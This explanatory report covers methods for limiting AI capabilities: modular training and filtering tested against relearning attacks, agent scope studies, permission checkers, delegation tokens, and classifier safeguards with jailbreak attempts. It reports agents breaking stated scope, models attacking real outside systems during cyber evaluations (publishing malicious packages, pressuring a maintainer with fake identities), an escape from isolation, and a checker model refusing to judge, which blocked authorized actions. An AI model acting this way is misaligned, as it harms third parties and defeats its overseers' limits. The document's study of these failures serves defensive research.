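Both numbers come from a curve fitted to the baseline's losses during training. For example, suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology text is 3.2 after 6,100 steps and 3.0 at the end. If a GRAM model with its virology module off has a loss of 3.2 on the same text, its compute ratio is 6,100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.61. It does as well as the baseline did after 61 percent of its training, so removal is only partial. A permitted subject should score about 1, and a perfectly removed one would score 0.

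Virology papers consist largely of ordinary words, which a model can learn to predict from other text, so even a model that has never seen a virology paper will score well above 0. A ratio of 0.61 therefore does not mean that the model knows 61 percent of the facts. These ordinary words may also be one reason why the ratios look so much weaker than Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold slowdown, since their medical test excluded non-medical tokens.

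### What GRAM removed

The first test used a model with 26 million parameters and about 2 million artificially generated children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, each had their own module. With only the alien module on, GRAM scored 0.99 on stories about aliens and 0.61 on stories about deadlines. A filtered model that had never seen the deadline stories scored 0.65 on them. Across all profiles, removed topics averaged 0.77 with GRAM and 0.78 with filtering, so switching a module off was about as effective as never training on the topic.

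The difference also showed in the model's writing. One prompt described a boy named Samuel who wakes to a strange whirring sound outside his home. The model continued with a small, glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with Samuel seeing tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

For the second test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code. The modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized work such as modifying a company's internal code. Each restricted subject had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25 percent of the total. GRAM's results were close to those of five separately filtered models on general text, permitted subjects and removed subjects, and it used a fifth of the training compute.

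A simpler method did about as well as GRAM. It trains a core model on filtered data and then adds a small adapter (a set of extra weights) for each restricted subject. But performance generally fell when the researchers switched on several adapters together, which did not happen with GRAM's modules.

GRAM had a much clearer advantage when half of the training text had no labels. On models with 400 million parameters, removed subjects scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or adapters. Those two methods had to treat unlabeled text as harmless, so the models learned the restricted subjects from it. GRAM learned from the same text, but its modules seem to have absorbed much of the specialist knowledge, which disappeared when the researchers switched them off. GRAM did slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

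This result matters because no developer has perfect labels for a huge training set. But the researchers removed labels regardless of what the text contained, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of document, such as those in rare languages or with unusual vocabulary. If a module has seen no labeled examples of such documents, it may absorb less from the unlabeled ones.

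Finally, Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. The compute ratio for removed subjects fell as the models grew, and GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. The researchers suspect that small models mainly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text. Larger baselines also learn specialist facts, which a restricted model cannot learn. The trend is encouraging, but the two largest sizes had only one run each. GRAM also did better than expected on virology at 5 billion parameters, which the researchers attribute to a change in their training procedure.

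### How quickly retraining restores a capability

In a relearning test, researchers act as an attacker and fine-tune a copy of the model on the removed subject. They often measure how much text the copy needs to match the loss of a model that learned the subject normally. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used such a test to see whether they could strengthen filtering by also making the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on those documents. The table shows how many tokens about the removed subject the attackers needed in this experiment and in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia test.

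| Method | Biology, 254 million parameters (Shilov and colleagues) | Medicine, about 1 billion parameters (Glarou and Jaggi) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million | Not tested alone |
| Document filtering | 85–92 million | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | Not tested | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | Not tested | 0.23 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | Not tested |
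| Document filtering with opposite steps | Not tested | 2.09 million |

Comparisons within a column are more reliable than those between columns. The attacker needed about 900 times as much text to undo filtering in the first experiment as in the second, although the basic method was the same. The experiments used different texts and models, and Glarou and Jaggi searched for the training settings that restored the loss fastest. In such a test, how long a limit lasts therefore depends heavily on how hard the researchers try to break it.

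The token budgets in the second column are very small. At roughly 7,000 tokens per research paper, an attacker would need about 15 papers to undo filtering and 300 to undo the strongest method. That is a 20-fold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 percent of what the model processed in its original training. Anyone able to fine-tune a model could probably fine-tune it on that much text.

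O'Brien and colleagues found much greater resistance. Their filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, while earlier methods had typically failed within a few hundred steps. One likely reason for the difference is that they tested answers to factual questions. Loss on medical text can improve as a model learns the vocabulary and style of medical papers, even if it learns few of the facts.

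O'Brien and colleagues concede that even this budget is not very large. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and someone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think getting good data may be an attacker's main obstacle, because the WMDP questions and training texts cost more than $200,000 to produce. Text with truly dangerous information might be harder to assemble, but nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

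For GRAM, Roland and colleagues fixed the attacker's budget and measured how much capability returned. In the story test, the budget was 128 short passages per topic. The average compute ratio on removed topics rose from 0.77 to 0.86 with GRAM and from 0.78 to 0.87 with filtering. With MaxEnt, an unlearning method, it rose from 0.84 to 0.98, which means MaxEnt had hidden the topics without removing them. In the 800-million-parameter test, fine-tuning on about 0.5 million tokens per subject again reversed most of MaxEnt's effect, while GRAM resisted it about as well as filtering.

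Larger GRAM models appeared to resist relearning better, but part of this trend comes from the test's design. The attacker had 0.5 million tokens at every model size, while the amount of training text grew with the model. That was about 22 percent of the text on each restricted subject for the smallest model, but only 0.2 percent for the largest. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with substantially more data or computing power could partly restore the missing capabilities even in a filtered model.

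These tests assume that the attacker does not have the missing modules. A provider could delete them before releasing a model's weights. But if a hosted model offers several profiles, the modules are still on the provider's computers, and anyone who stole the complete weights could switch them back on without retraining.

### Entangled skills and knowledge supplied later

Skills shared by permitted and forbidden tasks remain a problem for all of these methods, especially in cybersecurity. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, while the core learned from ordinary program code. Switching off the module makes the model worse at predicting the text of security papers, but may do much less to stop it from finding flaws in programs, because a model that understands code well can notice mistakes in it. Roland and colleagues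 acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when capabilities overlap substantially.

They also did not test tasks of this kind. Lower loss usually goes with better performance on real tasks, but loss is an average over many words. A model could become much worse at predicting papers about viruses and still retain the one fact an attacker needs. A small increase in loss might also come from losing exactly the facts that matter. Tests on practical tasks would be more informative, although small models may fail them even when nothing has been removed.

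The largest model had 6.9 billion parameters in the filtering experiments and 5 billion in the GRAM experiments, and both were far less capable than current leading models. Filtering and GRAM both seem to work better as models grow, but a much more capable model might work out missing facts from related ones. Roland and colleagues do not know how instruction training would affect GRAM. If a company trained the whole model on conversations about every subject, some restricted knowledge might spread into the core. Rathi and Radford's results after chat training are reassuring about filtering, but not about modules.

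A model can also use knowledge from a prompt or a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, with help from another AI model. Their filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breakers made the models much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

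This weakness is more serious if the model can combine many technical papers into instructions that a novice could follow than if the attacker could have understood the document without help. In a hosted model, the ability to use supplied documents can also be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without dual-use knowledge and let only trusted users connect it to a database of that knowledge. That could work for facts about viruses, which fit in documents, but probably not for a skill such as finding security flaws, which takes practice as well as facts.

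## Tests and incidents with agents confined by instructions and permissions

A developer that cannot remove a skill from a model can still restrict what the model can reach when it acts as an agent. A chat model only produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. In an agent, the model requests an action, such as opening a file or contacting a website, by writing a tool call. The software around the model carries out the action and returns the result as text, and the model then writes its next request. What an agent can be used for therefore depends on which files, accounts and networks its tools can reach, as well as on what the model knows. The same model might tidy a folder in one product and be able to delete a company's customer records in another.

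A company can tell an agent not to change customer records. This is a *stated limit*, and it works only if the model follows it. The company can also give the agent an account that can read the records but not change them. This is an *enforced limit*, because the surrounding system rejects any change the model requests.

Enforced limits often follow the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and every user should have only the access their job requires, mainly so that accidents and errors do less damage. The principle is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent than to an ordinary program, because nobody may know in advance what the job will require. The agent gets stuck if the operator grants too little access, but if the operator grants too much,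 only instructions keep the agent from using the excess.

### The same tasks with and without a stated scope

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents obey such instructions when obeying means failing at the task. It consists of 30 security tasks in isolated test environments. In one, the agent gets an ordinary employee's account on a help desk website and has to check whether a bug exposes a secret code in a ticket that the account cannot open. The agent may try to open the ticket, but this never works. It can get the code only by using an internal function to reassign the ticket to itself.

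Each agent attempted the task both with no restrictions and with a scope statement that told it to avoid changing who owns a ticket. In all 30 tasks, no method permitted by the scope statement can obtain the code. An agent given a scope statement should therefore try the permitted methods and then stop, and one that hands in the code must have broken the rule.

An agent can break the rule without handing in the code, so another AI model checked the records of the failed runs for forbidden actions, including unsuccessful ones. Of 1,440 runs with a scope statement, 227 ended with the agent handing in the code, and the judging model found violations in another 331. In 46 of those 331, the agent had obtained the code but did not hand it in. Some agents recognized that they had gone out of scope and then looked for a permitted way to get the same result.

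| Model | Completed the task when unrestricted | Handed in the code despite the scope statement | Violated the scope statement, including failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 9.4% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 32.2% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.6 (35B) | 67.8% | 23.3% | 57.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 18.9% | 45.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.4% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 20.0% | 39.4% |
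| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 4.4% | 13.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2% | 4.4% | 24.4% |

The rates in the last column are somewhat too high. An expert reviewed 100 of the failed runs and found that the judging model had missed no violations, but that 14 of the 50 runs it had flagged contained no violation. Correcting for this lowers the rates by about 4 to 9 percentage points.

Opus 4.8 was more capable than Sonnet 4.6 but violated the scope less than half as often, so a more capable model is not necessarily less obedient. The low rates for Trinity and Nemotron are less reassuring, because these models rarely completed the tasks even without restrictions and may often have failed to reach the boundary.

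Caldwell and colleagues also compared two phrasings, a short casual message and a formal brief with separate lists of what was in scope, what was out of scope and which rules applied. Across all models, the violation rates differed by only 0.4 percentage points. Opus 4.8 broke the rules 11 percentage points more often with the casual message, but 30 tasks are too few to rule out chance. A company should still state the scope clearly, but writing the rules formally probably won't make an agent follow them.

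These rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, where an agent can usually finish the job without breaking a rule. The tasks also resemble hacking contests, and a model that recognized this might have behaved more carefully than usual or treated the rules as part of a game.

### Checking each action before it runs

Many coding agents ask the user to approve risky actions, but frequent requests interrupt long jobs, and users may start approving them without reading them. Several products therefore have an automatic mode in which a second model, called a permission checker, approves or blocks each action. The system enforces the checker's decisions, but the checker must infer from the user's words what the agent may do.

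In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The agents carried out 128 maintenance tasks, such as restarting services and deleting old files. A reference answer for each task listed what the agent was allowed to change. The agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions and 217 authorized ones.

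The checkers approved 54 percent of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80 percent in Qwen Code and 93 percent in Codex. They also blocked between 10 percent (in Codex) and 37 percent of authorized actions. None of the three was significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than an authorized one.

Missing information explains most of these errors. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files linked to a range of tickets. The reference answer allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but this limit was not in the request. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the checker approved. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The checkers could at best have guessed these rules, so the high miss rates partly reflect how vague the requests were.

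Using a stronger model as the checker did not solve the problem. When Claude Code's checker was switched to Claude Opus 5.5, missed actions fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but the model had refused to judge any action that reached the second, more careful stage of checking, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, it wrongly blocked 134, up from 23.

Yang and colleagues then added a scope statement to each request. For example, one statement allowed the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a particular person and a particular part of the software. The checkers judged the same recorded actions again, with these results:

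| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With scope statement | Authorized actions blocked: original request | With scope statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for the original requests differ slightly from the earlier ones because the checkers do not always decide the same way twice.

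In a further test, nine models used the same procedure to check the 143 out-of-scope actions and a sample of 84 authorized ones. With scope statements, the models approved 9 percent of out-of-scope actions, down from 58 percent, and blocked 9 percent of authorized ones, down from 25 percent. When they could also read the results of the agent's earlier commands, they approved only 2 percent of out-of-scope actions. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so a checker needs those results to find out whose job it is. Without a scope statement, the same information did not help overall, since knowing who owns a job is useful only if there is a rule about ownership.

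A checker can also identify an action as unauthorized and still approve it. Codex rates how well the user authorized an action and how risky it is. In one run with scope statements, it approved 16 of 30 out-of-scope actions that it had rated as poorly authorized and of medium risk, usually on the grounds that the effect would be small or reversible.

The scope statements also changed what the agents tried to do. With the original requests, 91 of 384 runs ended with out-of-scope changes. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the scope statements, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

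The test conditions were favorable. Yang and colleagues wrote the scope statements from the same reference answers they used for grading, so each statement contained exactly the rules the agent and the checker needed. Real users would have to think of those rules beforehand, and might leave one out or get it wrong. The study did not test incomplete statements or attackers who adapt to the checker.

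The perfect record in the reruns also contrasts sharply with the violation rates in *ScopeBench*, although both experiments stated the scope clearly. The models were different, but a more likely explanation is that the maintenance tasks could be finished within the rules. If so, an operator can make a stated limit more effective by checking that the task can be done within it.

### Passing an agent's limits to other services

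The people who run the websites that an agent contacts usually do not know what the agent is allowed to do, even if the company using it knows exactly. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving agents credentials that show other services who sent them and what they may do. The proposal extends OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets people give one online service limited access to their account on another, and OpenID Connect, which adds proof of the user's identity.

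One of their examples is an agent that buys a flight. The traveler could give the agent a credit card number and tell it to stay within a budget of, say, $600. But the budget would then be only a stated limit, and a malicious website might trick the agent into revealing the card number. With authenticated delegation, the purchase could work as follows:

1. The traveler logs in to an identity provider and registers the agent there.
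2. The traveler signs a delegation token, a digital document that identifies both the traveler and the agent. It permits the agent to spend up to $600 on a particular booking site, and it expires after a week.
3. The agent presents the token to the booking site, which already stores the traveler's card securely.
4. The site checks that the token is genuine and still valid.
5. If the agent tries to buy a $750 ticket, the site rejects the purchase.

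The limit holds even if the agent misunderstands the budget or somebody persuades it to ignore the budget. South and colleagues therefore recommend basing an agent's limits on precise rules that ordinary software can enforce, covering resources such as files, accounts and websites. They consider plain-language instructions too ambiguous to be the only protection. But plain language is easier for users, so they suggest that a model could translate a user's instructions into precise rules for the user to review.

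Authenticated delegation works only with services that check the tokens and enforce the limits. It is also better at controlling what an agent can access than what the agent uses that access for. A booking site can reject a ticket that costs too much, but an agent allowed to read a customer list and send email could use both to send invoices or to commit fraud. South and colleagues described a design but did not measure how well it works in practice.

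### When the expected confinement is missing

In 2026, several models entered real outside systems while researchers were testing the models' hacking skills. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents involving four of its Claude models. The tests were supposed to take place in a simulation, and each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet.

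Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the missing confinement to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests. Neither company noticed the problem until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran could have revealed it sooner. The instructions also did not say which systems the models were allowed to attack.

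In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models seemed to believe that everything around them was simulated. The September assessment revised this view. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized only about 1 percent as real.

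Anthropic suggested in July that the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had explained which systems were in scope, but a later experiment was less encouraging. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40 percent when the reminder came three steps earlier. It never stopped without a reminder. A scope statement at the start of the task might have worked better, because in the replays the model was already pursuing a harmful plan. Still, the result suggests that a stated limit can become less effective as an agent continues to work.

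The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, deliberately gave agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools. According to its August 2026 *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

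AISI had separated the agents from its internal systems, and that separation held. But it had set no comparable barrier between the agents and everyone else on the internet, and it had not specifically told them to leave outsiders alone because it assumed the models' training made such an instruction unnecessary. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task seem impossible within the intended scope, a kind of pressure that *ScopeBench* creates on purpose.

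AISI later replayed the incident in a simulation, editing the model's summary of its earlier work to test how much more information would have stopped Mythos 5 (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). With 16 added details indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, the model continued the attack in all 25 replays, although it usually said, when asked directly, that this would harm a real person. When AISI also added an explicit instruction not to attack, the model continued in 3 of 25 replays.

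The researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated security exercises that each named a permitted target. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 to 8 percent. The rate was 1 percent or less for the other four, including three newer Claude models. Those newer models also suspected much more often that they were being tested, so they may be less cautious in real work than these results suggest. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its rate is also hard to interpret.

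Real isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

### What the setting can limit

The experiments provide much better evidence about stated limits than about enforced ones. They show that clear instructions can prevent many violations, but that obedience varies greatly with the model and the pressure it is under. None measured how often a closed network or a read-only account stops a determined agent. AISI's barrier around its internal systems held in all 122 runs, but no agent tried to break through it. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack in the simulated exercises, the main reason it gave was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account, rather than a moral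 objection. This suggests that such obstacles can stop an agent that ignores instructions, but a more capable agent might find a way around them.

The incidents are evidence that these failures can happen outside a simulation, but they don't show how common the failures are, because the testers had switched off safeguards that normally accompany the models and had asked the models to attack something. Anthropic studied three of the incidents in depth and estimates that the permission checker in Claude Code would have blocked two of them. The incidents also show that operators can be wrong about which limits exist, so they should test whether an agent can reach the internet rather than rely on documentation. UK AISI paused its riskiest tests after the incident. It resumed most of its testing after adding tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure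 environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Giving an agent an acceptable way to stop may also help. In one case that Anthropic replayed, an internal research model had lost contact with its assigned target and then attacked outside systems. In the replay, when the instructions let it end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four steps.

All of these measures work only if whoever controls them wants to limit the agent. An employer can keep an agent away from customer records, and a traveler can cap what an agent spends. But an intruder who builds an agent on someone else's model chooses the agent's tools and will give it a network connection. The model's provider can't remove that connection and can only refuse some of the agent's requests or refuse to serve the intruder.

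## Public models that withhold help according to the request

The provider of a hosted model can examine each request and choose how much help to give. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions that differ in how much help they give. Claude Fable 5 is available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights but fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to selected organizations.

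Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 when no safeguard triggers. The public model therefore has all of the restricted model's capabilities, and the limit depends entirely on recognizing which requests to withhold them from.

### The path of a request

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a long report on tests of the two models, describes how the company screens Fable 5's traffic for harmful cybersecurity requests:

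1. A probe, like those in the scoping experiments, reads the model's activations in every conversation.
2. If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model trained as a classifier examines it.
3. The system combines the two verdicts and either lets Fable 5 answer or blocks it.
4. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to a weaker model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8.
5. The user sees a notice that a different model has answered.

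This saves computing power because the classifier runs only on conversations that the probe has flagged. For software that uses the model through the API, the system instead blocks the request and returns a reason, and the developer has to set up any fallback.

A maintainer and an intruder who each ask a model to "find the security flaw in this code" will probably both get an answer from Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's classifiers block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones such as looking for vulnerabilities, and some that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls the blocking of probably harmless requests a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

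The system also checks text that the user did not type. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page, explains that a file, a stored memory or a web search result can trigger a block. After a switch, the conversation stays with the weaker model unless the user switches back, and even then the original request may trigger the classifier again.

### Which requests the safeguards catch

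At launch, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Fable 5's answers). Anthropic reported that they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average.

Individual users' experiences can differ greatly from that average. Someone who only edits contracts might never see a fallback, but Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, acknowledged in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to the weaker model.

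Anthropic's restrictions covered so much of biology because the subject is dual-use. In one test, models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell. Gene therapies use this kind of virus to deliver their contents, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Mythos-class models did better than specialized protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds that researchers who develop live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The company later wrote that it had knowingly launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months.

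### Why most flagged sessions are harmless

Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag honest users if malicious ones are rare. In this invented example, 100 of 1,000,000 sessions are malicious, and the classifier catches 99 percent of those and wrongly flags 4 percent of the rest:

- Malicious sessions flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- Harmless sessions flagged: 999,900 × 0.04 = 39,996
- All flagged sessions: 99 + 39,996 = 40,095

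Only 1 in 405 flagged sessions is malicious. A classifier that caught every malicious session would catch 100 instead of 99, so reducing the false positive rate would raise that share much more. At a rate of 0.6 percent, the classifier would flag about 6,000 harmless sessions, and 1 in 62 flagged sessions would be malicious.

The provider therefore cannot treat a flag as proof of bad intent. If it closed the account behind every flagged session, it would punish about 400 honest users for each malicious one. It also cannot easily have people review 40,000 conversations before users get answers.

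A classifier that blocks 99 percent of malicious requests may stop a smaller share of attackers, because an attacker can try again and keep using any wording that works. So the classifier may block a much higher share of ordinary malicious requests than of requests from people who have studied it.

### Why fallback costs less than refusal

If the system refused every flagged request in the example, 39,996 harmless sessions would end without an answer. With fallback, those users get an answer from a model that was until recently among the company's best. Suppose this is a fifth as bad for them as a refusal, which is also an invented figure. The false positives then do as much damage as about 8,000 refusals would. Because each mistake does less harm, the provider can use a wider safety margin.

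But the 99 malicious users also get a response from the weaker model, so fallback is safe only if that model cannot give them what they want or refuses to. Anthropic's tests show what an attacker loses by getting Opus 4.8 instead of the stronger Mythos 5, which the company ran without safeguards to measure its full ability.

| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
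| Find a flaw that causes a memory error, without hints | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Build a working exploit from known crashes in the Firefox browser's code | 88.4% | 8.8% |

Opus 4.8 was fairly good at finding flaws but seldom turned one into a working attack. Falling back to it therefore hinders a maintainer repairing the code much less than an intruder trying to exploit it. This is about the best situation for fallback, because the weaker model mainly lacks a skill that only attackers and some professional testers need. Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards and may refuse the request.

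Falling back to a weaker model helps less in advanced biology. A scientist designing a drug may need exactly the ability that the weaker model lacks, so the fallback may be little better than a refusal. The choice of weaker model also has to change over time, because it must stay useful enough for honest users but too weak to help with a serious attack.

### Attempts to get past the classifiers

A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. A narrow jailbreak works for a particular task, while a universal jailbreak works for most or all tasks of a given kind. Universal jailbreaks worry Anthropic more, because an attacker who has one does not need to find a new trick at each step.

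The safeguards did well when nobody tried to evade them. In one test, models tried to exploit flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but took an average of 27 turns to do so. An attack that develops over many steps may look like ordinary programming at first.

Anthropic also gave outside testers a series of attack tasks that older Claude models could usually complete, so if Fable 5 did not complete them, the reason was probably its safeguards rather than a lack of ability. A bug bounty, which pays people to find weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though some participants attacked similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. Another tester found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests, even when the tester used 30 publicly known jailbreaks.

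UK AISI got further. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably a complete one. AISI was still working on the method when Anthropic released the model, and it cautioned against using the time it had needed to compare Fable 5 with other models. Still, its result qualifies the bug bounty's by showing that a skilled team could make real progress in days. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand only "several days of continuous attack" by top experts, and planned to repair them when someone broke through.

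Researchers at Amazon reported that they had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The report led to a government order that took both models offline for part of June. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the technique had only produced responses within the safety margin and had not exposed any ability unique to the Mythos class.

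Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. But the classifier also made Fable 5 fall back more often during routine programming and debugging. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

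The episode suggests that counting jailbreaks is a poor way to judge a safeguard. Anthropic, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, began drafting a scale that rates a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on added capability.

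### The hidden limit on building rival models

One safeguard in the original release of Fable 5 worked without notifying users. It applied to requests about developing leading language models, such as designing the computer systems that train them. Willison (2026) noted the day after the launch that users would never know if the model had stopped helping them.

According to the original system card, as quoted on the programmers' forum Hacker News, Anthropic would make Fable 5's answers to these requests less effective rather than fall back to another model. It would do this by methods such as altering the prompt, steering the model's activations or adjusting a small set of weights. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

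Anthropic gave two reasons for the limit itself. It feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models without equivalent safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical limit would also stop people willing to break those terms.

Researchers and developers objected strongly, above all to the secrecy. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called it "shockingly hostile," according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. Secrecy makes it hard for a researcher whose experiment fails to know whether the idea was bad or the model withheld help. Users can't report false positives they don't know about, and outsiders have little way to check the 0.03 percent estimate.

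Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reproduces Anthropic's reply that people can probe a visible safeguard to learn where it triggers. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, so Anthropic could release it quickly and expect very few false positives. This is a real advantage, but it depends on hiding where the safeguard triggers from honest users as well as attackers.

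The company ended the secrecy within 48 hours, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Flagged requests then fell back visibly to Opus 4.8, as they did in the other restricted subjects.

This did not answer the objection to the limit itself. *Behold Mythos!* compares the limit to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build competing programs. Limits on hacking protect people outside the company, whereas this one also protects the company's market position. Anthropic's concern about an unsafe race may be sincere, but its commercial interest means it is not a neutral judge of which research to slow down.

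### Changes through December 2026

On August 7, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. The company had rewritten the rules separating permitted from restricted content, asked experts to review them, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. Users could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and most textbook biology, and clinicians could use it for more of their work. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, now to the newer Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

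The 85 percent figure counts fallbacks of every kind. A classifier can trigger fewer fallbacks by distinguishing requests better or by letting more of them through. Anthropic said it had verified that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. That check is necessary, but "generally" does not specify how many such requests now get past the classifier.

Cybersecurity safeguards also became less intrusive. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60 percent fewer interventions per session. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of these interventions. DJI had faced similar complaints about its no-fly zones.

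By December the same system covered Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Blocked requests about biology, chemistry or building advanced models went to Opus 5, while those about offensive hacking still went to the older Opus 4.8. The fallback model may have been chosen separately for each kind of danger. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning had no fallback. Users could turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request would then pause the conversation so that they could edit the request.

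To discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic began charging for some requests that it blocked before producing any answer. The charges applied to biology, distillation and the development of advanced models, where Anthropic said its false positive rates were lowest. Honest users could therefore pay for requests in these subjects that the classifier blocked by mistake.

Safeguards of this kind had spread beyond the Fable models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that classifiers check every request to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and that the company also considers signs of how trustworthy an account is, so the decision no longer depends on the request alone.

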